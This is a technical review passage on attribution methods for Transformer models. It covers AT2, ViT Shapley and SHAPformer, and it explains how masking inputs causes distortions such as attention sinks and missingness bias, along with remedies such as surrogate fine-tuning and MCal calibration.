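ContextCite has to delete text and rerun the model for every new statement. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, moved this cost into a training stage with a method called AT2. It rests on the idea that the attention weights of some heads are a good guide to what the model uses, while those of other heads are not. AT2 learns one coefficient θ for each head and scores a group as follows:

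score of a group = Σ θₕ · (attention that head h gives to the group)

The sum covers all heads in all layers. For each head, the method adds up the attention weights on the group's tokens and averages them over the tokens of the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, which took about 64,000 runs. To explain a new statement, AT2 needs only the attention weights from the original run. Even recomputing those weights took less than half the time of an ordinary run.

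Its training ablations mask attention instead of deleting text. In the main description, the mask hides the chosen tokens in every layer and head, which is hard masking. An appendix instead mentions setting the attention scores to zero. If that means the scores before the softmax, it would not fully hide the tokens.

In tests on summaries, question answering and written reasoning, AT2 did about as well as a separate sparse fit for each input, which used many ablations. A simple average over all heads did much worse on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself.

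AT2's scores are not in the units of v and don't add up to a known total, because training optimizes their correlation with the measured effects, which stays the same when all the scores double. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights leave out interactions between tokens. Heads that attend to both warfarin sentences would give both credit, but the formula would not show that either could replace the other.

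ViT Shapley, by Covert and colleagues, estimates Shapley values. They trained a second image Transformer, the explainer, to predict each patch's contribution to every class in a single run. Training uses attention masking, and the value function comes from a surrogate model, a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on masked images.

Nobody has to compute exact Shapley values for the explainer to learn from. During training it sees an image and proposes contributions φᵢ, and the surrogate model supplies v for some random coalitions of patches. The loss is the average squared error of the predictions:

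L = average of [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ over the patches i in S ]²

The coalitions are drawn with probabilities proportional to the KernelSHAP weights, so the explainer in effect learns to solve the KernelSHAP regression for any image. A final step spreads any shortfall equally over the patches so that the contributions add up to the correct total. If an explainer proposed 4, 3 and 0 for sentences A, B and C, the total would be 7 instead of 8, so this step would add a third to each and return 4.33, 3.33 and 0.33. The total would then be right, but A's contribution would still be 1 too high and C's 1 too low.

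Covert and colleagues proved that a low loss guarantees a small error. With d patches and a loss of L* for the exact Shapley values:

average error ≤ √( 2 H (L − L*) ), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)

The error is the straight-line distance between the explainer's list of contributions and the exact list. For 196 patches, H is about 5.9, so the bound is roughly 3.4 times the square root of the excess loss.

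The guarantee is hard to use for measuring an explainer's error because L* is unknown. L* is above zero when groups interact, since even exact Shapley values then predict v imperfectly. In the warfarin example L* is 6.44. The explainer that returned 4.33, 3.33 and 0.33 would have a loss of 7.11, and the bound would give √(2 × 1.5 × 0.67) = 1.41, which is exactly its error. Someone who saw only the 7.11 could not tell whether the explainer was poor or the inputs interacted strongly. The loss can still rank explainers trained on the same task, and Covert and colleagues recommend it for that.

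To measure the error directly, they ran KernelSHAP on 100 photographs until its estimates converged and used the results as the reference. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs, or about 40,000 with paired coalitions, to match the accuracy of one run of the explainer. The explainer's contributions had a correlation with the reference of nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 on average for the others, so they are good approximations but not exact values. Training took about 19 hours for the photographs and 60 hours for a set of X-rays, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many images to explain.

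### How errors in the masked runs reach the contributions

The four axioms determine how to divide v but place no condition on v itself. Eggen and colleagues note this about their own method, which saves runs by building v from attention weights and gradients. The resulting Shapley values are faithful to this substitute v, and describe the model only as well as it does.

The same applies when v comes from masked runs. If the model reacts to the gap itself, the measured v is the intended value plus a distortion. By the additivity axiom, the measured Shapley values are then the intended ones plus the Shapley values of the distortion. Changing a single entry in the warfarin example shows how large the effect can be:

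| Value function | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 8 |
| v(∅) = 3 instead of 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 5 |
| v(C) = 6 instead of 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 8 |

In the second row, the model's output is biased towards "yes" when every sentence is masked. This lowers each sentence's contribution by 1 point and shrinks C's to a quarter of its proper size, although the unmasked output is still 8.

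The third row is more troubling. The model gives a confident "yes" when given only the sentence about the dose, perhaps because such a fragment never occurred in training. C's contribution is then larger than that of either warfarin sentence. The total is still 8, A and B still get equal credit, and all four axioms hold, so the problem can't be detected from the contributions.

Leave-one-out would give 0, 0 and 2 in all three rows, because it only uses runs with at most one group hidden. Those runs are the closest to ordinary inputs, but they don't reveal redundancy. Shapley values detect redundancy by also testing small coalitions. They give each coalition size the same total weight, so for an image with 196 patches, half of every contribution's weight comes from comparisons that start with fewer than 98 patches visible.

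## How models behave when much of the input is masked

Even when a hard mask removes the hidden tokens exactly, the model still computes an output from the remaining tokens. If it was trained only on complete inputs, it never learned what that output should be.

### What changes for the visible tokens

An image Transformer that divides each image into 196 patches normally receives all 196 in every training example. If 150 are masked, it receives 46 patches at scattered positions, so the input is shorter and more fragmented than any it was trained on.

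A language model's training includes more relevant cases. The model trains on texts of many lengths, and the causal mask lets the third token of every text attend to only three tokens, including itself. But in training, those few tokens are always adjacent and at the start of the text. Masking 500 consecutive tokens in the middle of a prompt leaves two visible tokens 501 positions apart with no tokens the model can attend to between them, which never happens in ordinary text.

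Masking also concentrates attention on the tokens that remain, so each attention output is an average over fewer values, and averages over few values vary more. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of the effect. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity c to a common direction, but is otherwise random. With attention weights αᵢ, the expected squared length of the attention output is:

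c² + (1 − c²) Σ αᵢ²

When a head attends equally to n tokens, the sum is 1/n. With c = 0.5, the output has a typical length of 0.50 for 196 tokens, 0.52 for 49, 0.66 for 4 and 1 for a single token. Hiding three quarters of an image would barely change the length, and the effect becomes large only when a head has just a few tokens left to attend to. Real heads often concentrate on a few tokens, so hiding those could have a large effect with far fewer tokens hidden.

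Peng and colleagues built this model to explain a difference they had measured in ordinary runs of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first layer, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 for the first token, which can attend only to itself, and 0.59 for a token 64 positions later. Llama has learned to use this difference, so masks can also disrupt its behavior by changing these lengths.

### Attention sinks

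An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when no visible token is useful to it. Language models usually give the spare attention to the first token, which in many models is a fixed marker with no meaning of its own. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks and found that every head in Llama-2-7B beyond the first two layers attends heavily to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token receives 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

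Masking the attention sink removes a large part of the softmax denominator. If the first token is the sink and had 80% of a head's attention, masking it raises the weights of all the other tokens fivefold, and a head that was adding almost nothing now makes a full-sized update.

Xiao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model processing a very long text keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens to save memory. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it hardly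 mattered which ones.

The damage varied widely between models. In a similar test, keeping the first four tokens lowered perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 for Llama-2-7B, but only from 17.90 to 12.12 for Falcon-7B.

The model predicted well, though slowly, when the program discarded the stored keys and values and ran it afresh on just the recent tokens, so shortening the text did not cause this collapse. In a fresh run, the new first token can take over as the sink. In the truncated run, however, the program had computed all the remaining keys and values while the old sink was visible, and no other token had taken its place. A mask that starts in a late layer, or covers only a band of layers, risks the same failure if it hides the first token. A mask applied from the first layer gives the model a chance to adapt.

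Peng and colleagues measured how well models adapt by removing the start marker before the first layer. They counted the share of heads that give more than 30% of their attention to whichever token then comes first:

| Model | Heads using the first token as a sink, with marker | Without marker | Cross-entropy with marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
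| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

Llama lost sinks only in its first two layers. From the third layer on, the share was 95.4% with the marker and 95.3% without it. Mistral lost nearly all of its sinks, but its predictions improved slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window. The marker soon falls outside that window, so the model had to learn other ways to switch a head off. Losing a sink is therefore not always harmful, and a result in one model is weak evidence about another.

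A hidden start marker might have caused the inflated gains that Goodall and colleagues measured under masking. Peng and colleagues found that removing the marker raised cross-entropy by about 0.09 nats (0.13 bits) per token in Llama-3.2-3B, the model Goodall and colleagues used. That increase seems too small to explain the inflation by itself, unless a missing marker does much more harm when the visible text begins at a later position.

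Masks can also create sinks. In Llama, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is never mixed with information from other tokens. The feed-forward blocks of the first two layers detect this and turn the token's vector into a very long one that points in nearly the same direction for every text. Peng and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that blocking any token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones is enough to turn it into a sink. A mask that isolates part of a prompt can therefore make later tokens attend to the start of that part for reasons unrelated to its content. This may have contributed to the many correct answers that became wrong when Huynh and colleagues isolated each image from everything before it.

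Image models have similar tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work on tokens with unusually long vectors in vision Transformers. This work led researchers to add "register" tokens, which have no image content. In models that combine images and text, sinks also form on patches that carry little information. Hiding a patch of plain sky could therefore change the prediction by removing a sink. The patch would deserve some credit because the model used it, but a person looking at the explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had looked for sky.

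### Ablating attention while keeping the first token

In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues designed an ablation around this problem. They gave six language models of about 7 billion parameters prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer. They paired each prompt with a version without the negation, making 648 pairs from 162 questions in four wordings. The models scored the right answer higher on 92 to 97% of the prompts without negation but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones.

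Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was promoting words associated with the named concept, such as "frog", whether or not the prompt negated it. To test this, they switched off attention at the last token by letting that token attend only to itself and the first token. They acknowledge that this is the same as an attention knockout of all the other tokens. They left the first token visible because heads attend to it by default when they have no specific task, so an ablated head ends up in a state that the model often produces on its own.

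Their measurements make this plausible. Averaged over all heads and layers, the last token already gave 63.9% (OLMo-2) to 79.5% (Llama-3.1) of its attention to the first token and itself, so the ablation redirects about a fifth to a third of the attention. But the average can hide large differences between heads. A head that attends to the word "not", for example, may give those two tokens very little attention, and the ablation will then change its output much more.

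Leaving the first token unmasked also reveals nothing about the rest of the prompt. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its keys and values are the same in every prompt that begins with the same start marker.

Switching off attention in every layer from a middle or late one through the last raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69%. Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts, which inflates these figures somewhat. A second experiment, on Llama, gives better evidence that the ablation did more than cause general damage. Accuracy fell sharply when they ablated a short band of layers around layer 14, rose when they ablated a band around layer 17, and hardly changed when they ablated much later layers. They also held the attention weights in all other layers at their original values, so later heads could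 not compensate by attending elsewhere.

It is less clear how much of this success depends on leaving the first token visible as an attention sink. Repeating the ablation with that token also masked, and comparing the damage, would show this directly.

### Image classifiers with half the picture missing

Most direct measurements of heavy masking come from image classifiers, and the two best-known studies are from 2022. Jain and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and the vision Transformer ViT-S (22 million). They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and removed more and more 16-by-16-pixel patches. For ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for ViT-S they dropped the corresponding tokens. They removed patches in random order, or starting with the most or the least important ones.

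When Jain and colleagues removed half of each picture at random, ResNet-50 assigned a large share of the photographs to a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S continued to use all the classes about equally often. A model that guessed at random would also spread its answers evenly, so they looked at individual predictions too. ResNet-50 soon changed its answer even when they removed the least important patches first, which suggests it was reacting to the black squares that replaced the patches and not to the lost information. ViT-S usually kept its answer even when large parts of the image were missing.

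They also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to check how close the new answers were to the original ones. Once a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50 switched to classes that were largely unrelated to its original ones. When ViT-S changed its answer, it usually chose a related class.

In more recent work, Kang and colleagues cite these results as their reason for dropping tokens when searching for misleading image features. They add examples in which ResNet-50 mistakes a partly blacked-out panda for a soccer ball, while a vision Transformer with dropped tokens still recognises it. But they remove at most 20 of 196 tokens when measuring confidence, so their measurements don't test the heavy masking that Shapley values require.

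### Missingness bias in explanations

Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME, a popular method that scores regions of an image. LIME switches off random combinations of regions, usually by filling them with a colour, and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from which regions remain. The colour is arbitrary, so a good explanation should not depend on it. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly, but only because a dropped token has no colour, so this agreement doesn't show that the explanations were right.

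A second test is more informative. They removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. If the ranking reflects what the model uses, its predictions should change quickly. They tried four rankings on each network:

| Source of the ranking | Effect on ResNet-50 | Effect on ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | About the same as random | Changes predictions fastest |
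| Same design, trained from a different random start | About the same as random | Second fastest |
| The other network | About the same as random | Few changes |
| Random | Changes many predictions | Few changes |

On ResNet-50, the black patches changed the predictions wherever they were, so the test could not separate real explanations from random ones. Missingness bias had made both the explanations and the test unreliable.

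Jain and colleagues also retrained the ResNet-50 and the ViT-S with half the patches removed at random from every training image. The retrained ResNet-50's predictions changed much less often when patches were removed, and the test could now distinguish the network's own explanation from the others. The retrained ViT-S behaved much like the original. They concluded that vision Transformers don't need retraining when the tokens for removed patches are dropped.

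### A less favourable measurement

Covert and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They used a larger model, ViT-Base, and tested seven ways of handling missing patches. Five used the original classifier:

- masking attention before the softmax
- masking it after the softmax
- setting the patches' pixels to zero
- setting the token embeddings to zero
- inserting random patches from other images

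The other two used copies of the classifier that they had fine-tuned on incomplete images, one with attention masks and one with zeroed pixels.

They measured how far the prediction moved from the one for the full image, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a full-image prediction f and a masked prediction g, it adds up over the classes y:

KL(f‖g) = Σ f_y ln(f_y / g_y)

The measure is zero when the masked-image and full-image predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. With fewer than a quarter of the patches missing, most of the methods did well. Beyond that, predictions from the five methods without fine-tuning drifted increasingly far from the full-image prediction. This included attention masking, even though it deletes the patches exactly. Some drift is unavoidable because hiding patches removes information. But both fine-tuned copies had the same information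 and stayed closer at every level of masking, so part of the original classifier's drift occurred because it handled missing patches poorly.

The two fine-tuned copies performed about equally well. After fine-tuning on images with missing patches, it seems to matter little whether the patches are masked or zeroed. Attention masking avoids giving the model misleading content, but this result suggests that when most of the image is missing, fine-tuning matters more than the removal method.

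Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree about whether a vision Transformer needs that practice:

| | Jain and colleagues | Covert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs in 1,000 classes | Photographs in 10 classes, X-rays in 2, pets in 37 |
| Main measures | Changed answers, mix of predicted classes | KL divergence from the full-image prediction |
| Standard of comparison | ResNet-50 with black patches | The same classifier after fine-tuning |
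| Patches missing in the extra training | Half | Any number from none to all |

KL divergence can detect changes that a count of changed answers misses. If masking lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem, the KL divergence is 0.23, but the answer is still "dog", so the count doesn't increase. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, however, because Covert and colleagues report a similar pattern for accuracy.

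The standard of comparison probably matters more. ViT-S with dropped tokens clearly outperformed a ResNet-50 given images with parts covered by black squares, but it can still do worse than a Transformer fine-tuned for the task. The share of the image removed matters too, since vision Transformers performed well in both studies when little was missing. The type of image may also play a part. Covert and colleagues note that the ten-class photographs show large objects, which remain recognizable after many patches are removed. Computing both measures for one model, on the same images, before and after fine-tuning would separate these explanations.

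The less favourable result is the relevant one for Shapley values, because they change when a probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, even if the model's answer stays the same. Jain and colleagues found that retraining hardly affected ViT-S's answers, but this doesn't establish that its probabilities were right.

### Fine-tuning a copy on masked inputs

Covert and colleagues' fine-tuning teaches a copy g of the classifier to reproduce the predictions of the original f when patches are missing. For each training image, they draw a number of visible patches evenly between 0 and 196, choose that many patches at random, and mask the rest. They then adjust g to reduce:

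loss = average of KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ) over images x and visible sets S

Here x_S is the content of the visible patches. The original f always sees the whole image, and the fine-tuning needs no labels.

It may seem odd to ask g to match a prediction that depends on patches it can't see. To find out what g learns, fix one visible set and its content. Many complete images are compatible with that content, and f may give each of them a different prediction. Let f̄ be the average of those predictions. For any one image:

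KL(f‖g) − KL(f‖f̄) = Σ f_y ln(f̄_y / g_y)

The logarithm on the right is the same for all the compatible images, so averaging over them only replaces f_y with f̄_y. The right-hand side then becomes KL(f̄‖g), which gives:

average KL(f‖g) = average KL(f‖f̄) + KL(f̄‖g)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on g. The second is never negative and is zero only when g equals f̄. So the loss is lowest when g predicts the average of f over all inputs that share the visible content.

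Suppose a photograph shows an animal's body, but its head is hidden. In half of the full photographs compatible with the visible part, f gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and in the other half 0.3. The best g gives 0.6, the average of the two. Its average KL divergence from f is 0.205, the lowest possible for a model that receives only the body. A g that gave 0.9 would match f exactly in half of the photographs, but its average divergence would be 0.516.

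Swapping f and g in the formula, to give KL(g‖f), would change the best answer to 0.66, because that version averages log probabilities rather than probabilities.

This average is the conditional removal that Covert, Lundberg and Lee recommended in their survey of removal-based explanations. Conditional removal draws the missing values to fit the remaining ones, but fine-tuning trains g to predict the average without generating any missing patches. It also makes the baseline easy to interpret, because with every patch hidden, the best g returns the average prediction over all images. For ten equally common classes, that is about 10% each if f is accurate. A model that was never trained on fully masked images might favour one class, which would distort every group's contribution.

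In practice, g only approximates the average. No two photographs share the same 98 visible patches, so g has to infer what the hidden patches might contain from similar images. It also reproduces f's mistakes, which is appropriate if the aim is to explain f. Because g learns which visible patches predict the hidden ones, it may use content that f does not use, so an explanation of g may not apply to f.

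Hertel and colleagues trained their forecasting model with random masks from the start, which avoids the need for a second model. Covert and colleagues point out that this approach can't help someone who wants to explain an existing model.

### Correcting only the outputs

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights and can be expensive for a large model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose leaving the model unchanged and correcting only the numbers it returns. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that the model gives for a masked input, one per class, and computes:

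corrected logits = Wz + b

W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. Suppose a classifier gives a brain scan a logit of 3 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy", and masking irrelevant parts of the scan raises the "healthy" logit to 4. If masking raises that logit by 2 in most scans, the correction can learn to subtract 2 from it, which restores the right answer, "tumour".

To fit W and b, the program runs the model on pairs of complete and masked inputs, then minimizes the cross-entropy between the corrected output for the masked input and the class the model predicted for the complete one. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. It took at most five seconds in Sridhar and colleagues' timing runs. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking because the bias grows with the share of the input removed.

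They tested it on medical images with a vision Transformer, on medical exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and on tables of patient data with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured missingness bias as the KL divergence between how often the model chose each class on masked inputs and on complete ones. If a two-class classifier chose each class equally often on complete inputs, a value of 0.17 would mean that it chose one class about 78% of the time on masked inputs.

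On one of the three image datasets, the unmodified model with blacked-out patches had a bias of 0.170. Using an attention mask instead lowered the bias only to 0.150, while MCal lowered it to 0.009. The mask followed Jain and colleagues' approach, so their finding that dropping tokens removes the bias evidently doesn't hold for every model and dataset. Sridhar and colleagues note that medical images vary less than ordinary photographs, but say nobody knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data.

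XGBoost accepts missing values without modification, but on two of the three datasets, using this feature made the bias worse than filling the gaps with average values did. A model that can represent missing inputs, including a Transformer that accepts attention masks, may still not have learned what to predict when inputs are missing.

Sridhar and colleagues hid up to 90% of the words in the language model's input by replacing each with the string "UNKWORDS". They also tried deleting the words, masking attention to them, and fine-tuning Llama on incomplete questions. After fine-tuning, the bias was still 0.15 on one set of questions and 0.17 on the other, compared with at most 0.03 for the fine-tuned image models. This suggests that missing words are harder to learn to handle than missing patches, though the difference may also reflect how long the models were trained. The measure covers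 only the choice among the listed answers, so it gives little evidence about the text that a language model writes freely from a masked prompt.

MCal often had less bias than the retrained models. This surprised Sridhar and colleagues, because retraining can change everything that MCal changes and much more. They suspect that MCal did better because it uses a separate correction for each masking level, since a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining. The results show that a simple correction can remove much of the bias, although retraining sometimes did better in longer training runs on tabular data.

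The measure also favours MCal because it depends only on how often the model predicts each class. A model could predict every class with the right frequency and still be wrong about most inputs. Two other results partly address this concern. The correction raised accuracy at every level of masking, and it improved explanations of brain scans from LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP). When everything except the top-ranked regions was masked, those explanations preserved more of the model's confidence. Part of that gain may come from the corrected model handling masked scans better in general, rather than from better rankings.

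MCal can't recover information the model has already lost. If a masked tumour scan and a masked healthy scan each produce the logits 3 and 4, their corrected outputs will also be the same. Fine-tuning could train the model to distinguish the two scans.

MCal's target also differs from the average that Covert and colleagues' method learns. MCal compares its output with the class the model chose for the complete input, ignoring how confident the model was. In the hidden-head example, f chooses "dog" when the probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the other class when it is 0.3, so the target is "dog" half the time and a perfect correction would return 0.5 instead of 0.6. This makes little difference if the model is nearly always certain, but it changes the contributions when the model is often unsure.

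Using a separate correction for each masking level also causes a problem for Shapley values. If revealing one more group moves the input from the 50% correction to the 40% correction, part of the measured change comes from switching corrections. A single correction for all levels avoids this but removes less of the bias. It may also change the prediction for the complete input, which is the prediction being explained.

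The method needs the logits for both complete and masked inputs, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works best with few classes, because W and b grow quickly as classes are added. Four types of brain scan require 20 numbers in W and b, while 1,000 image classes require about a million. Correcting a language model's next-token predictions over a vocabulary of 37,000 would take about 1.4 billion. For such cases, Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large corrections or allowing each logit to depend only on its own original value. The second option cuts the count to 74,000, but it prevents the correction from using one class's logit to adjust another's.

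## A forecasting model trained to work with any subset of inputs

A new model doesn't need the fine-tuned copy or the output correction if its inputs are masked throughout training. Hertel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) trained SHAPformer this way. KIT's *Explainable AI for Energy Systems* mentions smart charging for electric cars and home batteries as future uses.

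### Hiding a variable or a day

SHAPformer predicts one week of hourly values from the week before. The main test uses data on electrical load (the power demand on the grid) from the German grid operator TransnetBW. The encoder receives one token for each of the 168 past hours, and the decoder receives one for each of the 168 hours it predicts. Every token contains the hour of the day, day of the week, month, holiday marker, temperature and precipitation. The past tokens also contain the load.

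The past load forms seven groups, one per day. Each of the other six variables forms one group covering both weeks, which makes 13 groups and 8,192 possible coalitions. SHAPformer masks at two levels because masking whole tokens can hide a day but not the temperature alone.

At the first level, within each hour, the model turns every variable into a vector and combines these vectors with a small attention step, called masked feature attention, before adding the position encoding. The query for this step is the sum of the variables' vectors. If a variable such as temperature is hidden, the model gives it no attention weight and leaves its vector out of the sum.

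The query must exclude hidden variables because it affects how much weight the visible ones get. Suppose only the hour and the weekday are visible, with scores of 1 and 0, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the query still included the hidden temperature, a cold day might raise the weekday's score to 1 and make the weights equal, while a warm day might lower it to −1 and give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The resulting vector would then carry information about the temperature, which the model could learn to use during training.

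The second level hides whole days. The encoder's self-attention masks the 24 tokens of a hidden day, so the other hours' tokens can't attend to them. Residual connections still keep each hidden hour's content at its own position, so the decoder's cross-attention must mask the same 24 tokens.

Besides the load, this second mask hides the day's temperature, holiday marker and other past values, even when those groups are supposed to be visible. Hertel and colleagues assume that this makes no difference, because the model needs those values only to interpret the load of the same day. That is plausible for the weekday but less certain for the temperature. If buildings cool slowly, two cold days could raise heating demand on the third whatever the load was, and some of the weather's effect would be wrongly attributed to the past load. One could test the assumption by hiding only the load within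 each hour's token and comparing the forecasts with those from the existing mask.

### What the model learns from random masks

For each training example, the program hides each input group with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. The model then predicts the following week's load, and training minimizes the squared error. The model minimizes this error by predicting the average of the real outcomes, ȳ, over all cases that share the visible inputs, whereas Covert and colleagues' surrogate learns the average of another model's predictions. Suppose the load at a given hour would be 8,000 MW on an ordinary day and 6,000 MW on a holiday, and one day in ten is a holiday. With the holiday marker hidden, the model should predict 7,800 MW. Revealing that the day is ordinary then adds 200 MW, and revealing that it is a holiday subtracts 1,800 MW. With a baseline of "not a holiday", the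 marker would get no credit on an ordinary day.

SHAPformer computes its Owen values from all 8,192 coalitions, treating the seven days of past load as one larger group. Hertel and colleagues call these values exact because the method does not randomly sample coalitions or replacement values. The masked predictions are still learned estimates of ȳ and can be wrong.

### Accuracy and speed

The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data for complete inputs. The plain Transformer has the same architecture but was trained without masks. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is an established forecasting model that also produces importance scores.

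| Model | Synthetic data | Load (MW) | Electricity price (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from one week earlier | 0.152 | 652.3 | 49.51 |
| XGBoost | 0.119 | 387.0 | 47.98 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.059 | 390.8 | 34.52 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.059 | 263.1 | 35.79 |
| SHAPformer | 0.060 | 265.9 | 33.00 |

On the load data, masked training raised the error by about 1%, or 2.8 MW. This difference could easily be chance, since an earlier version of the article gives the standard deviation over five training runs as 9.6 MW for SHAPformer and 9.1 MW for the plain Transformer. On the price data, SHAPformer did about 8% better than the plain Transformer, possibly because random masking reduced overfitting, as dropout does.

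Hertel and colleagues compared SHAPformer's explanations with those of three other methods applied to the plain Transformer. PermutationSHAP and KernelSHAP treat each input value separately. The third method, the paper's version of WindowSHAP, uses the same groups as SHAPformer but replaces hidden groups with values drawn from other data.

| Method | Seconds per explanation (load) | Importance error (synthetic, percentage points) | Variation between training runs (load, percentage points) |
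|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 136.65 | 11.09 | 0.50 |
| PermutationSHAP | 484.34 | 7.98 | 0.75 |
| WindowSHAP | 3.54 | 5.41 | 0.40 |
| SHAPformer | 0.60 | 1.64 | 1.60 |

SHAPformer was about 800 times as fast as PermutationSHAP. Most of that gain came from grouping the inputs, since WindowSHAP was 137 times as fast. Masking sped up the explanations by a further factor of about six. On the synthetic data, which has one more group, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds and WindowSHAP took 7.8. Hertel and colleagues attribute this to the exponential growth in the number of coalitions, but one more group only doubles that number, while SHAPformer's time rose 36-fold. Most of the increase probably came from the larger network they used for the synthetic data.

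SHAPformer took 3.46 hours to train on the load data, 13 times as long as the plain Transformer, and about twice as long as the plain Transformer on the price data. Its faster explanations make up for the extra 3.2 hours on the load data after about 24 explanations compared with PermutationSHAP, and after about 3,900 compared with WindowSHAP. Masking is only partly responsible for the extra time. On the load data, Hertel and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of the plain Transformer's to keep the masked training stable. On the synthetic data, where training took about 12 times as long, SHAPformer used vectors of 512 numbers, compared with 64 for the plain Transformer.

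Adding groups would soon make the exact calculation slow. Using two weeks of past load instead of one would give 20 groups and about a million coalitions. At the same speed per run, one explanation would take 77 seconds instead of 0.6, so Hertel and colleagues suggest sampling the coalitions in such cases.

### A test with known answers

Real data can't show which contributions are correct, so Hertel and colleagues wrote a program that generates artificial load curves. For each example, it picks a base level, adds a small seasonal shift and a daily curve, and weakens that curve on Saturdays and Sundays. One day in ten is a holiday and follows the Sunday curve. A slowly drifting multiplier rescales the result, and the program then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model also receives two irrelevant variables. No model can predict the noise, so the error can't fall much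 below 0.05, and SHAPformer's 0.060 is close to that limit.

The researchers also used the generator to compute the correct contributions. To find the expected load for a coalition, they kept its inputs fixed, drew the others 1,000 times and averaged the resulting curves. They did not redraw anything that the visible inputs determine. For instance, the hour of the day can be worked out from the points where the weekday changes, so the hour stays fixed whenever the weekday is visible. They then applied PermutationSHAP to these averages to get the reference contributions.

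An input's importance is its share of the total absolute contributions. With eight inputs, the average share is 12.5%, so SHAPformer's mean error of 1.64 points is fairly small and WindowSHAP's 5.41 is large. SHAPformer also assigned almost no importance to the two irrelevant variables. Its estimates of the inputs' contributions to individual forecasts were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.049 for WindowSHAP.

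These results are good evidence that SHAPformer learned reasonable predictions for many coalitions, because errors in those predictions would have distorted the contributions. They are weaker evidence that SHAPformer explains a model better than the other methods do, because those methods all explained the plain Transformer, which may rely on different inputs. WindowSHAP, for example, could describe that model correctly and still differ from the reference.

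The reference also defines the contributions in nearly the same way as SHAPformer. Both use the expected load given the visible inputs, whereas the other methods draw replacement values without fully accounting for how the inputs depend on each other. Both also treat the past load as a single group when dividing credit among the variables. WindowSHAP treats the seven days as separate groups, which defines a different game and can give different answers even for a perfect model. PermutationSHAP had the further disadvantage that its importance error was computed with only two random orders, because using the ten from the timing test was too slow for many examples.

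Applying WindowSHAP to SHAPformer would separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method. Fine-tuning a copy of the plain Transformer on masked inputs and computing Owen values from it would also do this. The reference gives only one contribution for the whole past week, so none of these results test how SHAPformer divides the week's contribution among the seven days.

### Masks that training rarely used

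SHAPformer underestimated the month's importance in the synthetic test. Hertel and colleagues suggest this is because the month's effect is small, at most 0.1 in either direction, and similar in size to the noise. The way they sampled the training masks may also have contributed.

When each of the seven days of past load is masked independently with 50% probability, most training examples have some days visible and others hidden. But the Owen values for the month, the temperature and the other variables treat the past load as one group, so they use only the cases where all seven days are visible or all seven are hidden. Each case occurs in 1 training example in 128, so together they make up only 1 in 64.

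This rarity doesn't seem to hurt forecasts from complete inputs. The synthetic data has 14 groups and 100,000 training examples, so one pass through the data contains only about six examples with nothing hidden. SHAPformer still came within about 2% of the plain Transformer's error on complete inputs, so it must have learned a lot from similar masks. Forecasting is harder when every day of load is hidden, because most other masks leave at least one day visible and the model can rely on that day.

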